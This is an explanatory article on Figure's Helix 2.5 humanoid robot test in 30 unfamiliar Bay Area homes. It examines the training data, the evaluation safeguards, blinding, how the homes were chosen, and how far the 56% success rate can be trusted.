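# Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes: how Figure tested a household humanoid and what the results show

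## The demonstration and its background

Helix 2.5 is a neural network that controls Figure 03, a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure. On 17 September 2026 Figure published a test in which the robot attempted household chores in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which Figure had used for training. The chores were tidying toys in a living room, folding towels and making a bed. The robot finished the chore in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. A partly finished chore counted as a failure.

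Brett Adcock (2026), Figure's founder and chief executive, announced the test in a thread on X, together with what he described as four hours of the robot at work. He wrote that Helix 2.5 was meant to test whether a humanoid can "enter a home it has never seen and immediately get to work". Figure's longer write-up is titled *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. "Zero-shot" here means that the homes and objects were new to the robot, though Figure had trained it on each of the chores elsewhere.

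*Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a clip in which staff throw things around a room and the robot takes about a minute and a half to go back and forth collecting them in a basket that a person has handed to it. The robot misses its first grasp at the last object, changes its angle and tries again. Folding four towels takes it more than five minutes. At a minute and a half each, the 237 successes alone would fill almost six hours, so the four hours of video are probably a selection, and the success rate has to come from Figure's count of the trials.

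### Why an unfamiliar home is hard

Robots had folded laundry and cleared tables before. Physical Intelligence, another company that builds robot models, argued in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is generalization, rather than agility or dexterity. Generalization means performing a learned behaviour in conditions absent from training. The company's example was a robot cleaning homes, each with different objects in different places.

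In Figure's test, nearly everything the robot saw or touched changed from one home to the next. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of Figure's write-up, lists the differences. Beds varied in height, frame and surrounding floor space. Towels varied in size and thickness, and the surfaces for folding them varied in height and friction. Toys of many shapes and materials lay among unfamiliar furniture, on different floors and under different light. Some of these differences affect what the robot sees, since the same toy looks different in lamplight and in daylight. Others affect how it has to move, since a bed close to a wall blocks the route that worked in the last bedroom and a lower bed requires a deeper bend.

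Fabric adds another difficulty. A toy block keeps its shape when gripped, but a duvet, as Figure pointed out in *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, has no fixed shape and no single correct place to grip. Each pull changes how the duvet lies, so the robot has to work out where to grip it each time.

The robot's own body adds another difficulty. Much research on generalization has used robot arms fixed to a table, or wheeled machines that need open floor to turn in, as the Chinese news service 腾讯科技 notes in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. A humanoid can step sideways between a sofa and a coffee table, but it has to stay upright while it does so. In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure said that walking and handling objects interfere with each other, because lifting an object shifts the robot's balance and taking a step changes what its hands can reach. Engineers have traditionally used separate controllers for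 the two, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches, grasps and walks again. Figure says the handovers between controllers are slow and brittle. Walking and handling objects as one continuous activity is called loco-manipulation. Making a bed requires a good deal of it, because the robot has to pull the duvet from one side and then walk round to the other. It must also move its head and torso to see what its arms block from view.

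### Figure and Figure 03

Adcock founded Figure, which is based in San Jose, in 2022. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) traces the company's robots from Figure 01, which appeared in 2023, through Figure 02, which handled more than 90,000 components at BMW's car factory in Spartanburg, to Figure 03, which was unveiled in 2025 and designed with homes in mind. Investors have valued the company at $39 billion. *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation*, a statement carried by one of those investors, Intel Capital, lists homes among the places where the funding is intended to put robots to work. Figure therefore had a large commercial stake in the result of the test, which it ran and reported itself.

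According to Fox, Figure 03 is 173 cm tall, weighs 61 kg, can carry 20 kg and walks at up to 1.2 metres per second. The Decoder gave its height as 168 cm in *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* when the robot came out. The hands matter more for household work. According to Figure's *Introducing Figure 03*, each palm has a camera, so the robot can still see an object when its arm or a cupboard door blocks the view from the head, and the fingertip sensors detect forces as small as three grams. Foam covers the points where a finger could get caught, and washable textiles cover the body. The robot recharges through coils in its feet while standing on a pad.

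### How a robot learns a chore

A robot's policy is the trained neural network that turns what the robot senses into movements. Many times a second, it takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next small movement, such as a turn of the wrist or a slight closing of the fingers. The robot's behaviour depends on the network's weights, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than on rules people write for each case.

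Figure trains its household policies by imitation learning. The network receives what the robot sensed at one moment of a recorded task and predicts the movement that came next. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded movements across all the recordings.

Such recordings have often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. This method produces the pairs of sensation and movement that the network needs, but every hour of recording takes an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time. The examples also come only from the rooms where the robots are. *RDT2* (2026), a research paper on a general-purpose robot model, notes that most systems consequently work well only in the settings and on the hardware used in their training.

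One way around the shortage is to use knowledge from other sources. A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text, mostly from the internet, that can interpret a picture and answer questions about it. A vision-language-action model extends this to movement, taking in camera images and an instruction and producing robot movements. In *Helix*, its post on the first model of that name, Figure described a robot that was told to pick up "the desert item" and reached for a toy cactus. A network can learn the link between cactuses and deserts from the internet, but it is unlikely to learn it from recordings of robot arms.

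Training usually proceeds in stages. The first stage, pretraining, is broad. Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, its dataset of first-person recordings of people doing household and other work. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on something narrower, in this case examples of one chore. A checkpoint is a saved, fixed version of the weights. Figure made three checkpoints from the same pretrained model, one for each chore, and according to 박정환 it used each of them unchanged in all 30 homes. The robot that made the beds was therefore running different weights from the robot that folded the towels.

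### From Helix to Helix 02

The first Helix, from February 2025, controlled only the upper body: the head, torso, wrists and fingers. Figure built it in two parts because large vision-language models, which contain broad knowledge, run too slowly to control a hand, and networks small enough to run at that speed contain little of that knowledge. The slow part, System 2, was an existing open vision-language model with seven billion weights. It converted the camera image and the instruction into a list of numbers representing what the robot should do, seven to nine times a second. The fast part, System 1, had 80 million weights. It used the latest list and a fresh image to set the position of the upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together on about 500 hours of teleoperated work, with a delay between their inputs to match System 2's lag on a real robot.

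Figure had already tested the first Helix on unfamiliar objects. It excluded every object handled in training from the evaluation, and reported that the robots could pick up thousands of small items they had not encountered before. The first Helix also used one set of weights for everything, with no fine-tuning for particular tasks, so in that respect it was more general than the three separate checkpoints of 2026. However, it did not control the robots' legs or do chores as long as making a bed. Soon afterwards, Figure reported in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* that the same architecture could pick towels from a mixed pile and fold them.

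Helix 02, from January 2026, extended control to the whole body and added a third layer, System 0, beneath the other two. Given an instruction such as "carry the bowls to the counter", System 2 interprets the instruction and the scene and produces a sequence of goals, but it doesn't plan footsteps or decide which arm to use. System 1, still running at 200 cycles a second, combines the current goal with input from the head cameras, palm cameras, touch sensors and joint positions to produce a target for every joint from the legs to the fingers. System 0 runs at 1,000 cycles a second and drives the motors towards those targets while keeping the robot upright.

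System 0 has only ten million weights and learned differently from the rest. Figure trained it to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments with randomly varied physical conditions. The company reported that the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A later upgrade let it use vision as well as the robot's sense of its own joints, according to Index.vn's *us startup figure scales humanoid robot production*.

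To demonstrate the whole arrangement, Figure had a robot unload a dishwasher, put the dishes away across a full-sized kitchen, then reload the dishwasher and start it. The task took four minutes and 61 separate actions, without human help. When its hands were full, the robot shut a drawer with its hip. In the months that followed, *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* showed a robot wiping surfaces and gathering toys, and Figure then showed two robots resetting a bedroom, including the bed, in under two minutes. Jungco (2026) reported in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* that a small team of robots sorted almost 50,000 parcels during nearly 40 hours on a livestream.

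Figure's earlier demonstrations are impressive, and they include a forerunner of each of the three thirty-home chores. But a video of one success doesn't show much about how often a robot fails. The Decoder made this point about the dishwasher demonstration, for which Figure gave no error rates. Figure's posts on the living room and the bedroom don't include any either. The parcel run is better evidence of endurance, but only for one job at one kind of workstation.

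It is unclear whether Helix 2.5 still has the three layers. The report by 腾讯科技 describes the new model's training at some length but doesn't mention them. According to the report, Figure built Helix 02 from a ready-made vision-language model, but started Helix 2.5 from random weights and pretrained it only on Index. If that holds for the whole network, the new model cannot contain the old System 2 with its knowledge from the internet, though it could still have a layer that does the same job. System 0 could be unchanged. The speeds of 200 and 1,000 cycles a second therefore describe Helix 02 and may not apply to the robot in the thirty homes.

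### The limit that Helix 2.5 was meant to remove

Helix 02 learned from data collected in the places where it would work. Fox and 腾讯科技 both call this the main difference between the two models, and 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report from another Chinese technology site, says Figure had to collect data at the target site before it could train the older model at all. So the robot in the dishwasher video handled a long and delicate job, but in surroundings that its training had covered.

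The requirement is tolerable for a factory or a parcel depot, where one round of data collection can recover its cost over months of identical shifts. It is nearly unworkable for homes, because each customer's house would need its own data collection, as 腾讯科技 observes, and moving the furniture might require another round. That would conflict with Figure's goal for 2026, which *Figure’s General Purpose Robot* describes as a robot that could start work in an unseen home and keep going for days with almost no human intervention. The September test is much more modest, with chores that last minutes and people who mess up the room again before each attempt, but it does address the "unseen home" part of the goal.

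Figure had been looking for a substitute for on-site data for some time. In *Project Go-Big*, it announced a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 residential units, to build a large pretraining dataset. It also reported that robots trained only on first-person video of people could find their way through cluttered spaces. That result concerned walking. To fold a towel or pull up a duvet, a robot must also reproduce what human hands do, using hands with different joints and strength. For Helix 2.5, Figure relied on human recordings for this too, then fine-tuned the model on examples of each chore from places other than the 30 homes.

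## Training before the robot entered the homes

Figure trained Helix 2.5 in two stages before the robot entered any of the 30 homes. It started with a network with random weights and pretrained it on Index. It then fine-tuned the result three times, once each for toys, towels and beds.

Given a picture of a bedroom, a network with random weights outputs meaningless movements. It has to learn from its training data even that the bed and the floor are separate objects. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) contrasts this with Helix 02, which started with a pretrained vision-language model. Anything Helix 2.5 had learned about beds and towels before fine-tuning came from Index, which makes Index's contribution easier to measure.

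智东西 and 腾讯科技 correctly report that one pretrained model was used for three behaviours, but no single checkpoint did all three chores. 박정환 also draws this distinction in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. A robot would have to switch from one set of weights to another to put the toys away and then make the bed. Figure has not reported a test of one checkpoint on all three chores, so it is unclear whether a single policy would have done as well.

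Figure had fine-tuned a policy on each of the three chores, and people had probably recorded all three for Index as well. Some coverage also wrongly implies that the chores were new. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*, describes them as tasks the robots had "never even seen before".

### Index

Index is a dataset and the app used to collect it. People earn money by using the app to record themselves at ordinary work from a first-person view. According to 爱范儿, Figure quietly opened the app in May 2026 under another name and made it public as Index on 25 August. Figure had first tried to buy such recordings, but found no vendor that could supply enough of them with the variety and quality it wanted.

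Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that, at launch, people in 108 countries had downloaded the app 264,000 times and uploaded over 16 million videos, and more than 44,000 of them were active each week. They recorded cooking, cleaning and laundry at home, as well as work in restaurants, factories, offices and logistics centres. Some videos showed more specific jobs, such as changing a car's oil or cleaning out cat litter. 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026) describes a second way of collecting video, in which a household books a worker through the app to do chores, and the worker records the job.

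At launch, users were uploading 30 minutes of video to the app every second, or 43,200 hours a day, which works out at about an hour a day for each weekly user. By September the rate had risen to 35 minutes a second, or 50,400 hours a day. Koetsier puts the number of weekly users at over 115,000 by then, which would mean less than half an hour a day each. So the number of users had more than doubled while uploads had grown by only a sixth. The newcomers may have recorded much less than the early users, or the launch figure may have been a peak, since 爱范儿 describes it as a speed that the app had reached at one point.

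Figure had paid contributors $15 million by the launch, or a little under a dollar per video. The much larger sums in the news coverage are mostly planned spending. The "billion-dollar bet" in Koetsier's headline is money that Figure promised in August to spend on data and computing over the following twelve months, so little of it can have gone into the model Figure presented in September. Figure has also committed $3.5 billion to computing capacity from Nscale, but 极客公园 reports that deployment will only begin in the second half of 2027.

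According to Figure, 1,000 hours of Index contain, on average, 373 different tasks, 1,146 different handled objects and 116 different environments. That is an average of between eight and nine hours of video per environment and less than three per task. This variety makes the dataset better suited to a robot that has to work in strangers' homes than 1,000 hours from one laboratory kitchen would be. The counts don't grow in proportion to the hours, because a second 1,000 hours would repeat many of the tasks in the first. A million hours would therefore contain far fewer than 373,000 different tasks. Environments probably repeat less, because each new contributor usually adds a new home or workplace.

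### From uploads to training data

Much of what people upload is unsuitable for training, and Figure processes it in five stages.

1. **Filtering.** Automatic filters check each video's technical quality, its picture and its content.
2. **Fraud review.** Analysts look at samples of each user's uploads for deliberate attempts to get past the filters. Contributors earn money from their recordings, so some of them have a reason to submit staged or recycled footage.
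3. **Removal of duplicates.** Software converts each segment of video into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar segments have similar lists. If a new segment is too close to one that Figure has already accepted, Figure discards it. Someone who films the same sink of dishes every evening would soon have little new to offer.
4. **Rebalancing.** Quotas control how much each task contributes to the dataset, taking into account how well a video matches the task that its contributor selected. Figure also groups the segments by their embeddings, because two videos with the same label can show quite different movements.
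5. **Labelling.** Figure generates text captions for every recording at several levels of detail. These are presumably where a network that started from random weights would learn what words such as "towel" refer to.

Rebalancing matters because people film some chores far more than others. Without quotas, a dataset like Index could easily fill up with recordings of laundry. *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* (张, 2026) is a Beijing newspaper report on companies that pay the public for such recordings. In it, 姚卯青, who heads the data supplier 觅蜂科技, said that recordings of people folding clothes had already flooded the market and that customers now wanted skills such as plumbing, car repair and hairdressing.

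Figure has not published how much video remains after the five stages, how many hours Index contains in total, or how much of Index went into Helix 2.5. The upload rates are therefore only an upper limit on how fast the training data grows.

### How much of Index showed the tested chores

Figure says that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. This matters because good results at bed-making would show little about what broad pretraining can do if Index consisted largely of people making beds. But a small share of a very large dataset can still contain many examples of a chore, so 爱范儿 goes too far in concluding from the low percentage that the robot had almost no preparation for each new home.

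How much footage 1.90% represents depends on the size of the dataset. *Xperience-10M*, a collection of first-person recordings for robotics research, has a stated length of 10,000 hours. 1.90% of that would be 190 hours, enough to film people making 5,700 beds at two minutes each. 姚卯青 told 张 that 10,000 hours had been a common size in the first half of 2025, but that requests from robot developers had since reached a million hours and some customers were now asking for ten million.

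The upload rate gives a rough upper limit on the size of Index itself. If people had uploaded 43,200 hours every day for the four months before the launch, the total would have been about 5.3 million hours. The real total must be well below that, because the app began with no users and the filters remove some uploads.

| Size of the dataset | 1.90% of it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 hours (the length of *Xperience-10M*) | 190 hours |
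| 43,200 hours (one day of Index uploads at the launch rate) | about 820 hours |
| 1 million hours | 19,000 hours |
| 5.3 million hours (the ceiling for Index at launch) | about 100,000 hours |

For comparison, the first Helix learned all its skills from about 500 hours of teleoperation. An hour of human video teaches a robot less than an hour of teleoperation, but even the amount in the second row of the table is not negligible.

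The tested chores may also have been unusually common in Index. With 373 tasks in 1,000 hours, the average task takes up about 0.27% of the time, and a chore at the 1.90% limit would take up seven times as much. Figure may have stated the limit to two decimal places because one of the three chores is at that limit, but the reports don't give each chore's share.

The 1.90% share also depends on how Figure defined each task. If "folding towels" was its own category, then videos of people folding shirts, sheets and blankets were counted in other categories, although they show many of the same movements. The low share is good evidence that Figure did not build Index around its own test, but weak evidence that the model had seen little of the three chores.

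### What a video of hands leaves out

Imitation learning needs sensor readings paired with movements, and a teleoperated robot records both. A video of a person folding a towel contains neither in a form the robot can use directly. It shows a thumb and finger closing on a corner of the towel, but not the angle of each finger joint or the force of the pinch. The hand or the cloth often hides even the fingertips from a camera at eye level.

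First-person video roughly matches the view from the robot's head cameras, but Index has no obvious equivalent for the other inputs that Figure listed for Helix 02, such as the palm cameras and fingertip sensors. If Helix 2.5 uses the same sensors, it must have learned to use most of them during fine-tuning.

People and robots also move differently. *Ψ0* (Wei, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open model for humanoid robots, lists differences in the frequency of actions, the dynamics of motion and the number of independently moving joints. If a robot copied the path of a person's elbow exactly, its hand could end up in the wrong place because its forearm is a different length.

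### Ways to learn robot movements from people

One solution is to describe human and robot movements in the same terms. Wei and colleagues use the position and rotation of each wrist and the positions of the five fingertips, a total of 24 numbers per hand. They pretrained a vision-language model to predict the next set of these numbers from a camera image and an instruction, using 829 hours of first-person video with tracked hands and 31 hours of data from humanoid robots. The model could then predict where hands should go, but it could not control a robot's joints. They froze it and trained a second network, on robot data only, to convert its internal representation into joint commands. Finally, they fine-tuned the system on a small number of teleoperated demonstrations of each task.

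In tests by Wei and colleagues, their system beat models pretrained on more than ten times as much data by over 40% in overall success rate. They attribute the result to the quality of the data and to training in separate stages. Earlier systems such as EgoVLA and In-n-On mixed human and robot recordings in one round of training, then calculated joint angles from the predicted hand positions. Wei and colleagues argue that mixing the recordings forces one network to learn two different patterns of movement at once. Figure also trains on recordings of people first and on the chores afterwards. But Wei and colleagues put careful selection ahead of volume, whereas Figure is pursuing both. The 829 hours of human video used in *Ψ0* equal about 1.90% of a single day's uploads to Index.

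A network can also learn from video of people without working out where their hands are. NVIDIA's *Gr00t-N1.5* (2025), a post about another open humanoid model, describes training a network to predict a compressed representation of what comes next in the scene, alongside the robot's movements. Human videos contain no robot commands, but they can still train the network to predict the scene. NVIDIA tested the method by having a robot pick up and place ten objects that were absent from pretraining. The robot succeeded 15% of the time without further training and 55% after training on human videos that included the objects. This is a clear gain, but the task is much simpler than making a bed, and the objects were no longer new to the network after the further training.

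NVIDIA also trained the model on artificial recordings of a robot at work. This avoids the mismatch between human and robot bodies if the artificial movements are physically realistic. After training on 50 such recordings for each of eight new actions, the model's success rate ranged from 15% for moving a computer mouse to 90% for pressing a button.

Other groups record more than video. For *RDT2*, researchers collected over 10,000 hours of people demonstrating household skills with a portable hand-held device. If the device resembles the robot's gripper, the recording contains the gripper's path, so researchers don't have to reconstruct it from images of fingers. *Xperience-10M* combines video with motion capture of the hands and the whole body. 觅蜂科技 gives its contributors a device that, according to 张, also records touch and force. This equipment makes each hour of data more useful but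 also more expensive. Index mainly collects video, so it can grow faster, but Figure has to recover the movements afterwards or find a way to train without them.

### What Figure has disclosed about its own method

*Project Go-Big* (2025) describes how Figure trained its robot to navigate without robot demonstrations, using only video that people recorded while going about their business in Brookfield's homes. Given an instruction such as "Go water the plants", the robot used its camera images to decide where to walk. The same network also controlled the robot's hands, but Figure did not claim that it had learned hand movements from human video alone. The post gives no success rate.

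Walking is a favourable case because people and robots both move with a velocity, meaning how fast they go forwards or sideways and how fast they turn. Software can estimate a person's velocity from how the view changes as they cross a room. The network's output was also a velocity, which a separate controller must turn into steps for the robot. Folding a towel has no such simple common quantity, because the outcome depends on how particular fingers grip the cloth.

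Figure has not disclosed what the Helix 2.5 network learned to predict from the Index videos. It may have been hand positions, future images or something else. None of the five processing stages Figure describes extracts hand or finger positions, though Figure may do this later or may not need to. Figure also has not said whether it added new parts to the network for fine-tuning, as Wei and colleagues did. The success rates in the 30 homes suggest that the robot learned something useful from the videos of people, but another laboratory could not reproduce the method from what Figure has published.

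### The task data

Fine-tuning adapted the pretrained model to the robot and to one chore. Figure has published very little about the fine-tuning examples. 腾讯科技 reports that they came from environments other than the 30 test homes, and Figure says that they did not include the toys, towels or bedding used in the test. The from-scratch model received the same task data.

Figure has said only that it used half as much demonstration data as it did for a Helix 02 policy on the same task. It has not published the number of hours or demonstrations for either model, so the reduction could be 50 hours or 5,000. It also has not said how it divided the demonstrations among the three chores.

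Figure has not said how it collected the task data either. The most likely method is teleoperation, which Figure used for the first Helix and Wei and colleagues used for their final stage. The from-scratch model provides some indirect evidence for this, because it was trained only on the task data and still completed 35 of its 420 trials. The data must therefore have contained enough information to control the robot's joints, which human video alone could hardly have provided unless Figure had first converted it into robot movements.

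Figure has not published how many places the examples came from, which may be the most important missing detail. "Other environments" could mean a hundred furnished homes or a few rooms at Figure's offices. If the company had collected bed-making data in a hundred bedrooms, one more unfamiliar bedroom would be a fairly small step for the robot, and much of its ability to cope with new rooms could have come from fine-tuning. With data from only two or three rooms, nearly all of that ability would have to come from Index. The poor results of the from-scratch model make the first possibility less likely.

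## What was unfamiliar in each home, and how that was checked

In the thirty-home test, "zero-shot" means that the homes and the objects handled were new to the robot, but developers also use the term in other ways. Figure used it for the first Helix's handling of new objects and, in *Project Go-Big*, for navigation learned without robot demonstrations. *RDT2* uses it for robot hardware the model has not controlled before. Two "zero-shot" success rates may therefore measure quite different abilities.

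### What was new and what was not

As Physical Intelligence put it, generalization must occur at many levels. A robot can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, it might fold an unfamiliar towel on a familiar table but fail to fold a familiar towel on a low coffee table. The table below lists eight things that can be new to a household robot.

| What can be new | New in this test? | Details |
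|---|---|---|
| Building | Yes | Figure collected no data in the 30 homes |
| Layout | Yes | The shape of the rooms and the space around the furniture differed from home to home |
| Furniture | Yes | The robot used each home's own sofas, beds and folding surfaces |
| Handled objects | Yes, compared with the task data | Figure has reported no comparison with Index |
| Starting arrangement | Yes, in every trial | Staff made a fresh mess each time |
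| Chore | No | Figure had fine-tuned a checkpoint on each chore |
| Instruction | Apparently not tested | Each checkpoint did only one chore |
| Robot body | No | Fine-tuning had already adapted the policy to the robot |

极客公园 points out that the robot did not work out for itself how to make a bed after hearing an instruction. Loading the bed-making checkpoint already determined which chore it would do, so it may hardly have needed the instruction. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether the robot could follow an unusual request, such as putting away everything except the teddy bear.

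It is unclear whether the baskets were new to the robot. Bernard (2026), in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*, a French news report, lists baskets among the things unknown to it. That seems to be his own inference, since Figure's statement about new objects covers only toys, towels and bedding. Every toy and folded towel had to end up in a basket, so if Figure brought the basket it had used in training, part of both the toy and towel chores was familiar.

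### The safeguards

Figure, as quoted by 智东西, says it did no "collection, fine-tuning, or adaptation" in the test homes or with the test objects. This rules out recording in a home beforehand, training on those recordings, and adjusting the model after the robot arrives.

The objects needed a separate check because a new home could still contain objects like those in the training data. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately before the experiment. An AI model then checked for overlap with the task data, and people reviewed the result. 爱范儿 reports that Figure also stored the objects apart, which prevents someone from accidentally using a test towel in a training session.

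It is harder to judge how strict the check was, because Figure has not explained how similar two objects had to be to count as overlapping. A search for exact matches would count a red toy car as new even if the task data contained the same car in blue. It also matters whether the reviewers looked at every object or only at the ones the AI model flagged, since in the second case they could not have caught a match that the model missed.

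Using a fixed checkpoint guards against picking a version of the policy that was merely lucky in the test homes. Training produces many saved versions, called checkpoints, and a developer has to choose one. Suppose Figure had saved 20 versions of the bed-making policy, all with a true success rate of 50%, and had tried each of them 140 times in the test homes. The best of the 20 would have scored about 58% on average, and the extra eight points would have come from luck. Figure says it used neither the robot's performance in the test homes nor its recordings from them to choose a checkpoint. It has not said what it used instead, though trials in other homes would have been a legitimate way to choose.

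All of this comes from Figure's account. SecurityLab's *Зашел, огляделся, навёл порядок* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that the company set the criteria and ran the trials itself, and that nobody has independently reproduced the test. The safeguards are the right ones for Figure's claim and more than most robot demonstrations offer, but outsiders can't confirm them without seeing the task data and the test objects.

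### Maps and blind evaluation

Mapping the home beforehand would be another form of preparation. A scan of the rooms before the trials would have given the robot the sofa's location before its cameras saw it. Figure's promise of no data collection seems to rule this out, but the statements reported from its write-up don't address maps directly, and a company might not count a floor plan as training data.

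The robot probably had no map of the homes. In its post on the living-room demonstration, Figure described Helix 02 as controlling the whole body directly from pixels, which leaves no obvious place for a map, and nothing suggests that Helix 2.5 works differently in this respect. It is unclear whether the robot remembered anything from one trial to the next. The 420 trials average 14 per home, so if it did, each home would have been truly unfamiliar only at the start. Figure could settle this by comparing the first trial in each home with the later ones.

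Reports also describe the evaluation as blind, but without explaining who was unaware of what. 爱范儿 applies the word to the whole evaluation, and 智东西 applies it to the comparison between Helix 2.5 and the from-scratch model. The usual meaning would be that the people running a trial didn't know which model was controlling the robot. At least three decisions could benefit from that:

- how widely to scatter the toys before the trial
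- when to step in for safety, which turns the trial into a failure
- whether the finished bed or towel meets the standard

Blinding would be easiest for the first of these, because staff could prepare the room before a computer picked the model at random. Blinding is much harder to maintain once the robot moves. The from-scratch model failed more than nine times out of ten, so anyone watching could soon guess which model was running, and someone who expects a failure may step in sooner. Scoring the final state from photographs would avoid part of this problem.

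Blinding also protects only the comparison between the two models from bias. If staff made the task easier by placing the toys close together for both, neither would gain an advantage, but both success rates would be too high.

### How staff reset the rooms

Before each trial, people scattered the toys over the floor, sofas, tables and elsewhere. They put down the towels without controlling which way they faced or how they creased, and messed up the bedding. 腾讯科技 reports that each trial had a different starting arrangement and that Figure applied the same reset conditions to every model it compared.

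Laboratories often return every object to a marked position instead. This makes two models easy to compare because both face the same problem, but it also lets a policy succeed by repeating nearly the same movements. Uncontrolled resets prevent this, and they matter most for fabric. Figure reported that when the first Helix learned to fold laundry, it adjusted its folding strategy to the towel's starting configuration. It also had to untangle towels before folding them. Laying a towel flat with one edge towards the robot would remove most of that work.

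Objects could still be arranged differently for each model under "the same reset conditions". For example, a toy may have been under the coffee table in one model's trial, while all the toys were in the open in the other's. Such differences should largely even out over 140 trials of a chore if staff treated both models alike.

Leaving the toys' positions uncontrolled also doesn't make them random. Someone resetting a living room for the tenth time that day may throw the toys roughly where they landed before, or avoid the gap behind the sofa because they will have to fetch the toy themselves if the robot can't. Figure could have drawn positions by lot beforehand, for example "one toy behind a chair, two on the sofa, one against a wall". Publishing a photograph of every starting arrangement would be simpler and would let others judge how hard the trials were.

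### Overlap with the pretraining data

The reported overlap check covered only the task data. Index is much larger and comes from homes all over the world, so it may well include some of the test toys and towels, or identical copies. NVIDIA's gains from human videos suggest that such overlap could help the robot even though Index shows human hands.

The same applies to the homes. Figure collected no data in them for the test, but Index contributors film wherever they live or work, and one could have filmed themselves cleaning a flat that Figure later rented. With 30 homes the chance is small, but it would be larger if any of the homes belonged to Figure's partner Brookfield.

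Figure could look for such cases by searching the embeddings of its Index videos for the closest matches to photographs of the test objects and rooms. It could then compare the success rates for toys with and without a close match. A large difference would mean the robot depended partly on having seen the particular object before.

Overlap between the test objects and Index would weaken the claim that the robot had never seen these towels. It would matter less for predicting how the robot will perform for customers, since their towels come from the same shops and will appear in Index too. That prediction would be less reliable only if the test objects were better represented in Index than those of an ordinary household.

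### Choosing the homes and the objects

Adcock said that Figure rented the 30 homes. The company has not explained how it found them, how many it considered or why it rejected any. The selection could be unintentionally biased, because staff looking for suitable places might have passed over a flat with steep stairs, a very narrow bedroom or a landlord worried about damage to the floor.

Such choices can change the result considerably. Suppose the robot succeeds 65% of the time in spacious homes and 30% of the time in cramped ones. With the same model and scoring, a test in 25 spacious and five cramped homes would give about 59%, while an even split would give 47.5%. Readers could check whether the mix of homes had affected the result if they had a list of the homes with floor areas, photographs and the success rate in each.

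爱范儿 reports that Adcock and Corey Lynch, Figure's head of AI, stressed in the launch video that the robot had succeeded at least once in every home. This is a weak standard, because with 14 trials in a home, a robot that succeeded only one time in five would still have a 96% chance of at least one success.

Figure also selected the objects. Buying them separately is a sensible way to ensure they are new to the robot, but it also lets the company choose toys that suit the robot's hands. 爱范儿 mentions Lego bricks on a carpet and a charging cable in a gap in the sofa as things that real homes contain. Each household's own toys and towels would also have been new to the robot, and Figure would not have chosen them. Figure did use each household's own furniture, which is probably the most convincing part of the design.

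All 30 homes were in the Bay Area, where Figure is based, so the task data may have come from nearby homes with similar beds, floors and room sizes. If so, the test would show that what the robot learned in some Bay Area homes carries over to others there. A thick futon on the floor of a small flat in Osaka would probably be a bigger change than any the bed-making policy has encountered. Testing in even three or four homes in another country would give a first indication of whether the success rate holds up, although Figure would need more homes to measure it well.

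### Thirty well-lit show flats?

According to 极客公园, a common criticism of earlier Helix demonstrations was that they always took place in a well-lit show flat. Its reporter thought the homes in the new video still looked very much like 30 well-lit show flats, but also called the test an impressive advance.

This is one viewer's impression of video that Figure chose to release, and some reported facts count against it. According to 爱范儿, Figure did not alter the homes for the evaluation, and 박정환 lists lighting among the conditions that varied between living rooms. Figure also released a clip of the robot moving through tight spaces, whereas a developer furnishing a show flat would normally leave plenty of room to walk.

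But a home can look like a show flat without any alteration. Rented homes are often clean and nearly empty of personal belongings when a tenant arrives, so almost everything lying about is something the robot is supposed to pick up. In an occupied home, the floor might also hold a laptop, glasses and the dog's water bowl, which the robot would have to leave alone. Keeping the original sofa doesn't recreate this mix of objects, and 爱范儿 also doubts that rented homes contain the full disorder of everyday life.

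The lighting part of the remark is easier to test. Someone could measure the light in each room and compare how often the robot succeeds by day and in the evening, using only the home's own lamps. Continuous video from the moment the staff open the front door would show whether they moved a chair, rolled up a rug or switched on every light.

Without such records, the most reasonable reading is that the homes differed a lot in layout and furniture but probably much less in clutter. If so, the 56% success rate applies to tidy, furnished homes where somebody has added a known amount of mess.

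### How to sample homes instead

A better sample would start by defining which homes the result should describe, for example all occupied homes within 50 kilometres whose residents would accept a robot. An outside organisation could draw addresses at random from that group and record every refusal. Figure would have to announce in advance its reasons for excluding a home, such as stairs the robot can't climb, and report how many it excluded. It would also set the number of trials per home in advance, so that nobody could add attempts in homes where the robot was doing well.

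Thirty homes are enough to find common problems. If one home in ten has a feature that makes the robot fail, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such home. For a feature found in one home in 50, the chance falls to about 45%. Figure could deal with this by deliberately including difficult groups, such as homes with small children, homes with pets and very small flats, and weighting the results by how common each group is.

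Testing in occupied homes would require residents to accept strangers and cameras, and a 61-kilogram robot that can fall over is a hazard around a toddler. The easiest people to recruit would be Index contributors, who already film their homes for Figure, but their homes are the most likely to be in the pretraining data.

### What a test of a new chore would need

To show that the robot could load a washing machine in an unfamiliar home without having been trained to load one, Figure would need more than new homes and new clothes.

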